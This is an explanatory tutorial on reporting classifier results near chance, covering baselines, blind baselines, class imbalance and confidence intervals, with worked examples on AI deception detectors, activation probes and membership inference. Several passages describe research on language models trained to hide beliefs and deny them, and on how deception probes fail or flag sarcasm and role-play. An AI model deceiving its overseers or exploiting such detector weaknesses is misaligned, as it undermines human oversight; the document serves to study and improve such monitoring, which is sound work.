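# Reporting classifier results that are barely above chance: effect size, variance and class imbalance

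## What a result barely above chance is, and why it is easy to misreport

A classifier is a rule that sorts items into classes, such as honest or deceptive, ill or healthy, or written by a person or by a machine. Its result is barely above chance when it does slightly better on a test than guessing would, such as 54% correct where a coin flip gets 50%. Such results are common in research on lie detection and brain scans, and lately in AI safety, where researchers build classifiers to catch language models lying. The classifier may have detected a real but small signal, or the result may be due to a flaw in the test or to luck, and we can't tell which from the percentage alone.

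Most classifiers learn from examples. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* (Kassraian-Fard, Matthis and colleagues, 2016), a tutorial on recognising autism from brain scans, describes the usual procedure. Researchers train the classifier on a training set of correctly labelled cases, then run it on a test set of new cases and compare its answers with labels they held back. Only the test results count, because a classifier's accuracy on the cases it learned from overstates its accuracy on new ones.

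For each item a classifier typically computes a number, the score, which is higher the more the item resembles what the detector looks for. A threshold turns the score into a decision: the classifier flags every item above the line. Moving the line down produces more flags, correct and mistaken ones alike. (People also speak of the score of a whole classifier, meaning its overall result on the test set. The context usually makes clear which they mean.)

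### The four counts

Suppose we run a classifier, detector A, on a test set of 2,000 transcripts of conversations with a language model. The model deceives its user in 100 of them and is honest in the other 1,900. The deceptive transcripts are the positives, meaning they have the property the detector is meant to detect, and the honest ones are the negatives. The share of positives, here 5%, is called the prevalence or base rate.

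Detector A flags 58 of the deceptive transcripts and 836 of the honest ones. These counts determine the other two of the four cells in its confusion matrix. *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (2025) defines a confusion matrix as a table that counts, for each pair of classes, the items that belong to the first class and that the classifier put in the second.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
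| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deceptive | 58 (true positives) | 42 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Honest | 836 (false positives) | 1,064 (true negatives) | 1,900 |
| Total | 894 | 1,106 | 2,000 |

The common rates are all ratios of these counts. The last column below gives the same rates for a rule that never flags anything.

| Rate | Meaning | Detector A | Never flagging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | share of all items that the detector classifies correctly | 56.1% | 95% |
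| True positive rate (recall) | share of positives that it flags | 58% | 0% |
| False positive rate | share of negatives that it flags | 44% | 0% |
| Precision | share of flagged items that are really positive | 6.5% | no flags to count |
| Balanced accuracy | average of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives | 57% | 50% |

A rule that never flags anything uses no information about deception, so its results serve as a chance baseline. Any rule that ignores its input has an expected balanced accuracy of 50%. For example, if a rule flags 30% of transcripts at random, it gets about 30% of the positives and 70% of the negatives right, which average to 50%.

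All five rates change when the threshold moves, but the area under the curve (AUC) does not. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies over its full range. The AUC is the probability that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative, with ties counting half, so chance is 0.5.

The example assumes that every label is correct, which is seldom a safe assumption for real test sets. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) ask how to label a model that developers have trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. The model may be deceiving Alice, or it may be responding by reflex, with no aim of making her believe anything. A model instructed to play a liar is just as hard to label. Cooney, Africa and Irving warn in *Did you lie?* (2026) that even a perfect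 detector may not reach 100% if some labels are wrong.

### Three true headlines

Detector A's counts give a balanced accuracy of 57%, and chance is 50%, so they support the headline "detects deception above chance". But "above chance" would also describe a detector at 99%, and readers can't tell from it that detector A also flags 836 honest transcripts.

The same result could also be described as "far worse than never flagging anything", since 56.1% accuracy is well below 95%. That description leaves out the fact that never flagging anything detects no deception at all. Accuracy gives every transcript the same weight, and there are 19 honest transcripts for each deceptive one, so it depends almost entirely on how the honest ones are classified.

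A press office would probably choose the description "finds 58% of deception", which omits that detector A also flags 44% of honest transcripts. The 58% is informative only when compared with that 44%, because a rule that flags a random 58% of transcripts also finds 58% of the deception on average, and a rule that flags everything finds all of it.

Meteorologists had this argument in the 1880s, after John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in tornado forecasting. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools those results into a single table of 2,803 forecasts. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times, and he missed another 23 tornadoes. Overall, 96.6% of his forecasts were correct. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time, and accused Finley of a "serious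 fallacy" in treating the two kinds of forecast as equally difficult.

Finley's forecasts scored 0.216 on Gilbert's measure, 0.523 on one proposed by the philosopher C. S. Peirce, and 0.142 on one proposed by the mathematician M. H. Doolittle. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a reference page from Australian weather researchers, lists nine different scores for the same table.

Peirce's measure is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. For Finley that is 54.9% minus 2.6%, or about 52 points; for the invented detector A it is 58% minus 44%, or 14 points. Finley's forecasts contained a good deal of information about tornadoes, yet they were less accurate than never forecasting one. So being less accurate than a rule of never raising an alarm is poor evidence that a rare-event detector has no signal.

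Researchers continued to judge classifiers by accuracy after Finley. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems*, a 2018 paper, cites a survey in which 201 of the papers examined (38%) did so. It also mentions several published methods that were less accurate than always naming the larger class. If a paper omits the class ratio, readers can't tell when this has happened. For example, a method with 97% accuracy is less accurate than always naming the larger class if that class makes up 99% of the data.

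### Four questions about one number

A reader needs answers to four questions to judge detector A's 57%, and a good answer to one does not make up for a missing answer to another.

Fifty percent is the right baseline if the only alternative is guessing. But if the deceptive transcripts in the invented set happened to be longer than the honest ones, a program that only counted words might also reach 57%, and detector A's result would then be no evidence that it can detect deception. Kassraian-Fard and colleagues guarded against this kind of shortcut by matching their 77 autistic and 77 other subjects on IQ, age and head movement.

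*Aviation Security* (2013), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes a small study at an airport abroad whose result depended on the comparison group. Passengers whom officers picked out for their behaviour went on to further questioning more often than passengers picked at random. The researchers then compared the first group with passengers of similar physical appearance, and the difference disappeared. They concluded that the first result was due more to profiling than to reading behaviour.

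Detector A caught 58 deceptive transcripts. If it had flagged them at the same 44% rate as honest ones, it would have caught 44. The finding rests on this difference of 14 transcripts, so to judge whether the score could be luck, we need to know how often a useless detector would catch 14 extra by chance.

A classifier's measured accuracy can vary widely between small test sets. In *Systematic Misestimation of Machine Learning Performance in Neuroimaging Studies of Depression*, Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier that told depressed patients from healthy people with about 61% accuracy. When they tested the same classifier on a thousand random sets of 20 people each, its accuracy ranged from 35% to 95%. With 100 people per set, it still ranged from 51% to 79%.

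AI safety research has the same problem. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked language models which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts. Each model's score had a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and almost all the scores were within the range that guessing would often produce. With so few pairs, it is easier to show a gap between models and experts than to show that a given model does better than chance.

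Statisticians use the term "effect size" for how large a difference is, regardless of how certain it is that the difference exists. A detector that correctly classified 50.2% of a million items, half of them positive, would almost certainly be better than chance, but it would be useless for most purposes.

In research on lie detection, results that are all "above chance" describe very different abilities. Four reviews examined by GAO, covering more than 400 studies, found that people who judge lies from behaviour are right about 54% of the time. For machine-learning models that work from what the speaker says, *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) reports a pooled accuracy of 74.4%, after an adjustment that sets chance at 50%.

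Someone who reads every transcript that detector A flags in the invented set goes through about 15 for each deceptive one, compared with 20 when reading at random. This is a small improvement, and the share of flagged transcripts that are deceptive falls further if deception is rarer than 5% in real use. Balanced accuracy does not measure this share. *The MCC-F1 curve* (2020) gives an example in which a classifier catches all 10 positives and wrongly flags 30 of 90 negatives. The classifier's balanced accuracy is 0.83, even though three of every four flags are false.

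### Wrong in both directions

Overstating a weak detector's accuracy gives false assurance. Between 2007 and 2012 the US Transportation Security Administration spent about $900 million on SPOT, a programme whose officers watched airport passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception. A government validation study had found that SPOT picked out high-risk passengers, such as those with forged documents, more often than random selection did. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) called that result inconclusive, partly because the officers knew which passengers had been chosen at random and the agency had collected data unevenly across airports and months. The Department of Homeland Security rejected GAO's recommendation to limit the programme's funding.

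PBS's *Government report says TSA behavior profiling not working* (2013) wrongly gave "the same or slightly better than chance" as GAO's figure for the success rate of the TSA's SPOT programme. GAO had used those words about human observers in the research literature, and there was no sound measurement of SPOT's own success rate.

Commercial detectors have the same problem. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. In April 2025 the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, alleged that independent tests on general-purpose text had found it 53% accurate, and an official compared the product to a coin toss. Whether 53% differs from a coin toss depends on how many texts the testers used and how many of those were AI-written, and the FTC's announcement gives neither number. Either way, 53% is far below the advertised 98%. The FTC's final order bars the company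 from making claims about effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence.

An AI developer who listed detector A as a safeguard would be making a similar mistake. The detector misses 42 of the 100 deceptive transcripts in the invented set. A transcript has a 5% chance of being deceptive before screening, and still has a 3.8% chance if the detector doesn't flag it.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a weak but real signal. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, trained language models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman, and to deny it when asked. They tried two older lie detectors on these models. One was a probe, a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, and the other used the model's answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions. Both had reached a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on models that had only been told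 to lie. On the newly trained models they fell to 0.52 and 0.50, which looks like guessing.

Their AUCs, however, were 0.75 and 0.62. The probe still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but the threshold was in the wrong place. The researchers had set it to flag 1% of a collection of ordinary answers. A threshold can easily be too strict for a new setting. A detector that catches 5% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of 0.52, however well it ranks lies above honest answers. An AUC of 0.75 also implies that some threshold would give a balanced accuracy of at least about 0.65. Anyone who saw only the 0.52 might have dropped a probe that could partly distinguish lies from honest answers.

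How much that matters depends on what the detector is used for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "strong hope" that lie detectors will support high-confidence claims about what a model believes from a "weak hope" that they will be one useful auditing tool among several. They think current methods are far from achieving the strong hope, but they find the weak one plausible. Smith and colleagues have doubts about the labels, but think a deception detector "with any signal at all" could help reduce risk.

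Weak results also often go unpublished. In the depression study, test sets that were too small underestimated the classifier's performance as readily as they overestimated it. But Flint and colleagues point out that underestimates are much less likely to be published, so the literature is skewed toward results that were inflated by chance.

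## Choosing the baseline that counts as chance

The score that guessing achieves depends on what the guesser knows. People usually take chance to be one divided by the number of classes, which gives 50% when the classes are honest and deceptive. Someone who knows that deception is rare can score higher than that by labeling every transcript honest without reading any of them.

### Guessing without reading the transcripts

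In the invented test set, 100 of the 2,000 transcripts are deceptive, so the prevalence p is 0.05. A rule that flags a random share q of the transcripts correctly classifies the deceptive ones it flags and the non-deceptive ones it doesn't. Its expected accuracy is therefore pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which equals 0.95 − 0.9q here.

| Rule | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coin flip (flag half at random) | 50% | 50% |
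| Flag 44.7% at random, as many as detector A flags | 54.8% | 50% |
| Guess in proportion to the classes (flag 5% at random) | 90.5% | 50% |
| Always answer "honest" | 95% | 50% |
| Detector A | 56.1% | 57% |

A coin flip's 50% accuracy is what someone would expect to get if they didn't know that deception is rare. Almost everyone does know this, so beating 50% on this test set means very little.

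Guessing in proportion to the class frequencies flags about the right number of transcripts but picks them at random. Its 90.5% accuracy is a fair baseline for a detector that also flags about 5% of transcripts. Detector A flags 894 transcripts, or 44.7%, and flagging that many at random gives 54.8% accuracy. Detector A classifies only about 27 more of the 2,000 transcripts correctly than random flagging at that rate.

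Always answering "honest" gets 95%, the best that any rule can do without looking at the transcripts. This is the baseline for a practical question: would we make fewer mistakes with the detector than without it? With detector A we would make 878 instead of 100. (That count treats a missed deception and a false alarm as equally bad, which they may not be.)

The candidate baselines differ more when there are more than two classes. In *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on a Japanese investor-relations task. The models read a company's reply to an investor's question and chose one of five labels, from strong refusal to strong commitment. Of the 253 replies, 139 were weak commitments and only two were strong refusals. Picking a label uniformly at random would be right 20% of the time, guessing in proportion to the class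 frequencies about 40%, and always answering "weak commitment" 54.9%.

The four models scored 61.7%, 56.1%, 55.3% and 54.2% on 253 replies. All four scores are well above the 20% baseline, but a rule that always gives the same answer scores 54.9%. The second-best model beats that rule by three replies, and the last model scores below it. An accuracy of 56% on 253 replies has a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 62%, so three of the four models are indistinguishable from the rule. The best model's interval starts at 55.7%, less than a point above the rule's score.

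Chang and colleagues call a model that scores below this baseline less useful than the trivial rule, but as with Finley's tornado forecasts, its predictions may still contain information about the replies. On macro-F1, which weights the five classes equally, however rare, the constant answer scores 0.142 and the four models score between 0.361 and 0.511. The baseline therefore has to be recomputed for each metric.

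### Blind baselines

Balanced accuracy and AUC correct for unequal class sizes, but not for classes that differ in some irrelevant way, such as length. To detect such differences, researchers use a blind baseline, a classifier that is given the items but not the thing under study.

The clearest case comes from membership inference, which tests whether a text was in a model's training data. Privacy researchers use these attacks to measure what a model leaks, and others want to use them in copyright disputes. A language model assigns a probability to each successive word or word fragment (token), and these probabilities tend to be higher for text it trained on. The simplest attack averages them into a single number, the loss, which is lower when the probabilities are higher, and classifies a text as training data if its loss is low. Another attack, Min-K%, averages only over the least probable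 tokens.

Testing an attack requires a set of members and a set of non-members. Outsiders seldom have a random sample of texts that the developer held out of training, so they have assembled test sets afterwards. WikiMIA, for example, uses Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from after the start of 2023 as non-members.

Attacks looked promising on such sets. In *SoK*, a review of the field, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) cite an AUC of 0.74 for an attack on LLaMA-30B with WikiMIA and 0.88 for one on GPT-3 with book excerpts. They count at least ten new attack methods in 2024 alone.

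A page written in 2023 differs from one written in 2016 whether or not a model trained on either. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five attacks on the Pythia models, whose training data, the Pile, has a randomly chosen test set. No attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on any kind of text except code from GitHub. They attributed the success of earlier attacks largely to the difference in dates.

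In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built classifiers that never query a model. These classifiers did better than the best reported attack on all eight published test sets the authors examined. Six of the comparisons are below.

| Test set | Measure | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WikiMIA | true positive rate at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
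| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Gutenberg books | true positive rate at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | true positive rate at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv papers, February against March 2023 | true positive rate at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The methods are crude. On WikiMIA, checking whether the latest date in a passage falls before 2023 identifies 52.3% of members, and counting words identifies nearly all of them. Even a one-month gap produces detectable differences. Papers on arXiv from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a file label for one conference's submissions.

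Das and colleagues describe the published attacks as "worse than chance", but that description should be read with some care. Several of the blind classifiers had the advantage of learning from labelled members and non-members, which an attack like Min-K% doesn't have, and two of the margins in the table are tiny. A better blind score removes the evidence that an attack detected anything other than dates, although it doesn't prove that the attack relied on them. The lack of that evidence is enough to make these test sets useless for measuring leakage.

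Meeus and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a single word-counting classifier, which got AUCs from 0.60 to above 0.99 on test sets that researchers had assembled after the fact. One of those sets came from earlier work by Meeus, who had matched the books on original publication date. The blind classifier still got 0.997 on it, because Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text at the start and end of its files. Cutting the first and last tenth of each book only lowered the AUC to 0.889. The remaining clues included old-fashioned formatting and racist vocabulary, which were rarer in the books released later.

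On random portions of the Pile, by contrast, the same classifier got an AUC between 0.48 and 0.55, depending on the kind of text. Filtering a random split can make members and non-members distinguishable. Duan and colleagues removed non-members that shared too many phrases with the training data, and after their strictest filter the blind AUC rose to 0.78 for medical papers and 0.86 for GitHub code. The remaining non-members were unusual enough for word counts to identify them.

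### A clean split, and a stronger attack

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gets a clean split from the order of training. Developers shuffle the training data before they start, so the texts a model processes before a given point differ only by chance from those it processes afterwards. If the developers have published the order and a copy of the model from that point, the earlier texts can serve as members and the later ones as non-members.

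For the Pythia models, they chose step 97,000, shortly before the end of the first pass through the data. They first checked the split with blind classifiers trained on 4,000 texts and tested on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. Then they ran six published attacks on five models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

| | AUC | Standard error | True positive rate at 1% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
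| Four blind classifiers | 0.490 to 0.505 | about 0.013 | 0.6% to 1.5% |
| Six attacks on five models | 0.487 to 0.513 | about 0.013 | 0.6% to 2.5% |

None of the 30 attack results has an AUC significantly above 0.5. The highest detection rate was 2.5%, from an attack called MoPe on the smallest model, where guessing would catch 1%. Privacy researchers care about attacks that identify a few texts with confidence, but this result may be luck because it is the highest of 30. MoPe's AUC on that model was 0.487, and its detection rate fell to between 0.6% and 1.5% on the larger models. However, the standard error of 0.013 is too large to rule out an attack with a true AUC of 0.52.

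These results come from attacks that need little compute. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested whether an attack that uses much more compute would do better. They trained 128 reference models, each on a random half of a pool of texts, so that every text was in the training data of some models and not of others. The attack, LiRA, checks whether the target model's loss on a text is more like the losses of the reference models trained on that text or the losses of those that weren't. Because the members are chosen at random, their dates and wording can't be used to distinguish them from non-members.

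LiRA does beat chance. When Hayes and colleagues trained models in the usual way, with one pass over an amount of data suited to the model's size, its AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. The AUC didn't rise steadily with model size. It was highest for the model with 85 million parameters and only 0.553 for the one with about a billion. Ten passes over the same data raised the AUC to 0.797 for a model with 140 million parameters, but developers of large models rarely train that way.

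The whole study took more than 4,000 training runs. An attacker would need to know the target model's design and training set-up, and have the resources to train many similar models. The leak was also limited, since identifying members did not make their text easy to extract. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members, 713 were members, but it would have taken about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of getting the model to reproduce even the most exposed of them.

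Language models may still leak information about membership even though the low-compute attacks failed. A raw score means little without its baseline. An AUC of 0.70 on randomly assigned texts is better evidence of leakage than 0.88 on books from different years, where a blind classifier gets 0.91.

### Baselines for probes

Probes raise the same problem, because a model's activations also encode the prompt's wording, length and topic. A probe may therefore predict a label well from information available in the text itself. The matching blind baseline is a classifier given only the text.

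In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) applied this test to probes for malicious prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on prompts similar to their training data, but a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases exceeded 95% in most of the same comparisons. The probes detected between 0% and 43% of harmful prompts from two other collections. They also flagged most prompts that kept the phrasing of a harmful request but replaced the harmful content with something innocent, such as a bomb with bread. A score of 98% can therefore be barely above chance when the baseline is a classifier that reaches 95% from the wording alone.

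A better test set uses similar wording in harmful and harmless requests, so that the words alone help a classifier less. XSTest, a collection of 450 prompts, pairs questions such as how to kill a Python process with questions such as how to kill a person. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four models and tested them on types of XSTest prompt left out of training. The probes' AUCs ranged from 0.878 to 0.931. The best text-only classifier, which used short sequences of characters, got 0.728, and prompt length alone got 0.508.

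On prompts from other sources, however, the probes' scores fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, and the text classifier's fell to 0.640. For one of the four models, the probe beat the text classifier by only 0.03. Tsatsos recommends a text-only baseline beside every probe, on at least one dataset that wasn't used to train the probe.

Topic and difficulty can also predict the label. Kazei (2026, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*) trained probes to predict, before a model had produced a word, whether it would answer a factual question correctly, and whether it would refuse or make something up. Kazei compared each probe with always predicting the most common outcome and with four classifiers that had no access to the model. One used the words of the question, another used numerical features such as its length, a third added the subject area, and the fourth also added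 a label for the question's expected difficulty.

For the model Qwen3-1.7B, the probe for correct answers beat the strongest of these baselines by at most 3 points, which was within the variation between test runs. The probe for refusals beat it by 7.4 points, about four times that variation. Both probes would have looked successful if they had been compared only with always guessing the most common outcome. Kazei suggests that the results differ because the model itself determines whether it refuses, whereas correctness depends on the world and the model need not represent it.

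Some probes pass such tests comfortably. *Structured but Silent* (2026) studies probes that predict what capabilities a request calls for. It reports that, on 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes got all three parts of the answer right 60% of the time, compared with 36% to 39% for three text-only classifiers.

For deception, it also helps to add honest texts that look dishonest. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence behind claims about misaligned AI, tested existing deception probes on sarcastic answers, falsehoods from a model playing a medieval peasant, and deceptive lines that a model was only translating or reciting. The probes often flagged these too. If the invented test set contained no such transcripts, detector A could get its 57% by recognising a deceptive tone.

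### Random labels

A powerful enough probe can also learn a task by itself, whatever the activations represent. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a check for this. The probes used activations from ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with its part of speech. The control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising each word's label.

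A linear probe got 97.2% accuracy on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2% on the control task. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%. The network's high accuracy on the control task means it could have got most of its part-of-speech score by memorising. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between real and control accuracy selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network.

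*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the design of the control task. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. This makes the control a different kind of task from the real one, so the gap between the two scores is hard to interpret.

A simpler control shuffles the real labels among the items and trains the probe again. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes a version for sequence-tracking tasks, in which the shuffled probes stayed at the score available from an item's position alone while the real ones mostly came close to 100%. (Repeating the shuffle many times gives a permutation test.)

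Shuffled labels can't replace a blind baseline, though, because shuffling breaks every link between label and item, including the irrelevant ones. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) gives both for a probe that identifies which of ten emotions a text describes:

| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Guessing among ten emotions | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Text-only classifier | 54.6% |
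| Probe | 63.6% |

The shuffled result suggests that the training procedure is sound, but only a comparison with the text-only classifier shows that the probe beats reading the words by 9 points, not 53.

### Choosing and reporting a baseline

1. List what someone could know about the items without the ability in question: the class counts, the length, topic and date of each item, and where it came from.
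2. Publish the number of items in each class. For every metric, give the score of the best rule that ignores the items, and for accuracy add a random rule with as many flags as the detector.
3. Train several blind classifiers on the same items as the detector, with as much tuning, and test them on the same test set. Name them all and use the strongest as the baseline. A blind score near chance shows only that these particular classifiers found nothing.
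4. If a blind classifier beats guessing, repair the test set, preferably by assigning items to classes at random. Then run the blind classifiers again, since the repair may have introduced a new difference.
5. Train the detector on shuffled labels. If it still beats guessing, look for an error in the procedure.
6. Test the detector and the strongest blind classifier on a dataset that neither trained on.
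7. Report the detector's margin over the strongest baseline beside its raw score, with an error bar on the margin.

Researchers often cannot randomly assign which transcripts are deceptive. Suppose that in the invented set, a classifier given only the word count reaches a balanced accuracy of 55%. Detector A's margin over the baseline then shrinks from 7 points to 2, but this comparison can mislead because the two classifiers may be using different clues. A more direct check is to sort the transcripts into five bands by length and compare detector A's true and false positive rates within each. If the gap between the two rates stays near 14 points in every band, length does not explain it. With only about 20 deceptive transcripts per band, though, each gap would be very uncertain.

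## Putting an error bar on one test set

With 20 deceptive transcripts in each length band, the gap between detector A's true and false positive rates is 14 points, with a standard error of about 11 points. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that results from testing one sample of items rather than another. It is easiest to calculate for a finished detector and a test set drawn at random from a large supply of similar items. The error bar then covers only the variation from sampling those items. It would be just as narrow if every deceptive transcript happened to be too long, and it doesn't show how the score would change if we trained the detector again.

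### The standard error of an accuracy

Suppose a detector would classify a share p of all such items correctly. Give each test item a 1 if the detector gets it right and a 0 if it doesn't. A single one of these scores has a variance of p(1 − p). The variances of independent items add up, so the number right among n items has a variance of np(1 − p). Accuracy is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root:

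standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Near chance, the standard error barely depends on the accuracy p, because p(1 − p) is 0.25 at 50% and 0.24 at 60%. It is about 50/√n percentage points, which is 11 points for 20 items, 5 points for 100 and 1.6 points for 1,000. The 11-point standard error accounts for much of the spread in the depression study's results on sets of 20 people. Halving the standard error requires four times as many items.

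By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent items roughly follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The range within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate is therefore a 95% confidence interval, meaning that over repeated samples about 95% of such intervals contain the true value. Detector A's accuracy of 56.1% on 2,000 transcripts has a standard error of 1.1 points and an interval of 53.9% to 58.3%. Nearly all of the precision in this narrow interval concerns accuracy on the honest transcripts.

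### Testing a score against guessing

The exact binomial test checks whether a score could come from guessing, and it needs no approximation. Someone who guesses on n items, with a 50% chance on each, gets exactly i right with probability C(n, i)/2ⁿ, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. Adding these probabilities for every i from the observed number correct to n gives the probability of doing at least that well by luck. If the total is 5% or less, the score passes a one-sided test at the 5% level.

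| Test items | Correct answers needed | Accuracy needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 15 | 75% |
| 50 | 32 | 64% |
| 100 | 59 | 59% |
| 200 | 113 | 56.5% |
| 500 | 269 | 53.8% |
| 1,000 | 527 | 52.7% |
| 10,000 | 5,083 | 50.8% |

A score of 56% correct is unremarkable on 100 items but very strong evidence of better-than-chance performance on 10,000. The FTC's complaint said that Workado's detector scored 53%. That would fall outside the usual range of guessing only if the test used about 1,070 texts or more, half of them AI-written. This figure assumes a two-sided test, which also counts results equally far below chance and so requires a slightly higher score than a one-sided test.

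In the invented set, detector A flags 894 of the 2,000 transcripts and catches 58 of the 100 deceptive ones. A rule that flags 894 transcripts at random would catch 44.7 deceptive ones on average, and would catch 58 or more about 4 times in 1,000. Luck in drawing the transcripts is therefore a poor explanation for detector A's result.

### Which interval to use

One weakness of the interval built from 1.96 standard errors is that it calculates the standard error from the observed score. If a detector flags none of 100 honest transcripts, its observed false positive rate is 0, so the formula gives a standard error of 0 and an interval from 0% to 0%, even though 100 transcripts can't establish that the detector never raises a false alarm.

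The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate for the true value. It contains every p for which the observed score p̂ is within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p. Solving for the two ends, with z = 1.96, gives

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The Clopper–Pearson or "exact" interval uses binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve. The 95% interval contains every p that gives at least a 2.5% chance of a result as high as the observed one or higher, and at least a 2.5% chance of a result as low or lower.

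A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each possible value of the true accuracy was before the test. The simplest prior makes every value from 0% to 100% equally plausible. After k correct answers and n − k wrong ones, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and the interval is its middle 95%. Given the prior, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of being inside this interval, an interpretation people often wrongly apply to confidence intervals.

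| Result | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Bayesian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 58 of 100 | 48.3% to 67.7% | 48.2% to 67.2% | 47.7% to 67.8% | 48.2% to 67.2% |
| 1 of 100 | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 0.03% to 5.4% | 0.2% to 5.4% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% | 0.03% to 3.6% |

The first row is detector A's true positive rate, where the choice makes no practical difference. The normal approximation is badly wrong in the other two rows, which matters when reporting a very low false positive rate.

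Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT is the central limit theorem), measured how often each kind of interval misses the true accuracy. They simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true accuracy, each with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. With 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, made by repeatedly resampling the observed answers, also fell short of their stated rate. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to theirs, and Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

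Those simulations drew the true accuracy evenly between 0% and 100%. This favors the Bayesian interval, whose prior makes the same assumption. It also includes many accuracies near the ends, where the normal approximation is worst. That problem mostly goes away for a detector near chance. If the true accuracy is exactly 50% and the test has 100 items, the normal and Wilson intervals both contain 50% whenever the score is from 41 to 59, which happens 94.3% of the time. If the true rate is 1%, the normal interval contains it only 63% of the time, mainly because 37% of samples produce no flags, while the Wilson interval contains it 92% of the time.

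Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval for small evaluations. Both take one line of code, so there is little reason to use anything else, even when accuracy is near 50%.

### How many items a small effect needs

A test can easily miss a real effect. The probability that it detects an effect of a given size is its power, and researchers often aim for 80%. To have 80% power in a two-sided 5% test, the gap between the true accuracy p and 50% has to cover 1.96 standard errors of a guesser's score plus another 0.84 standard errors of the detector's own score. Solving for n gives

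n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

| True accuracy | Items needed for 80% power |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | 194 |
| 57% | about 400 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 51% | about 19,600 |

Halving a classifier's distance from chance roughly quadruples the number of test items needed to detect it. Failing to beat chance on 100 items is therefore very weak evidence against a true accuracy of 55%.

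Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. On 92 items, a two-sided test requires 56 correct answers, or 61%. A classifier with a true accuracy of 55% reaches that threshold about 15% of the time, and when it does, its measured accuracy is too high by about 6 points or more.

### The error of balanced accuracy

The two proportions that make up balanced accuracy come from separate groups of items. Their variances add, and the averaging divides the sum by four. Writing TPR for the true positive rate, FPR for the false positive rate, and n₊ and n₋ for the numbers of positives and negatives, we get

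standard error = ½ × √(TPR(1 − TPR)/n₊ + FPR(1 − FPR)/n₋)

For detector A, the positives contribute 0.58 × 0.42/100 = 0.00244 under the root, and the negatives contribute 0.44 × 0.56/1,900 = 0.00013. The standard error is 2.5 points, so the 95% interval for the balanced accuracy of 57% runs from 52% to 62%.

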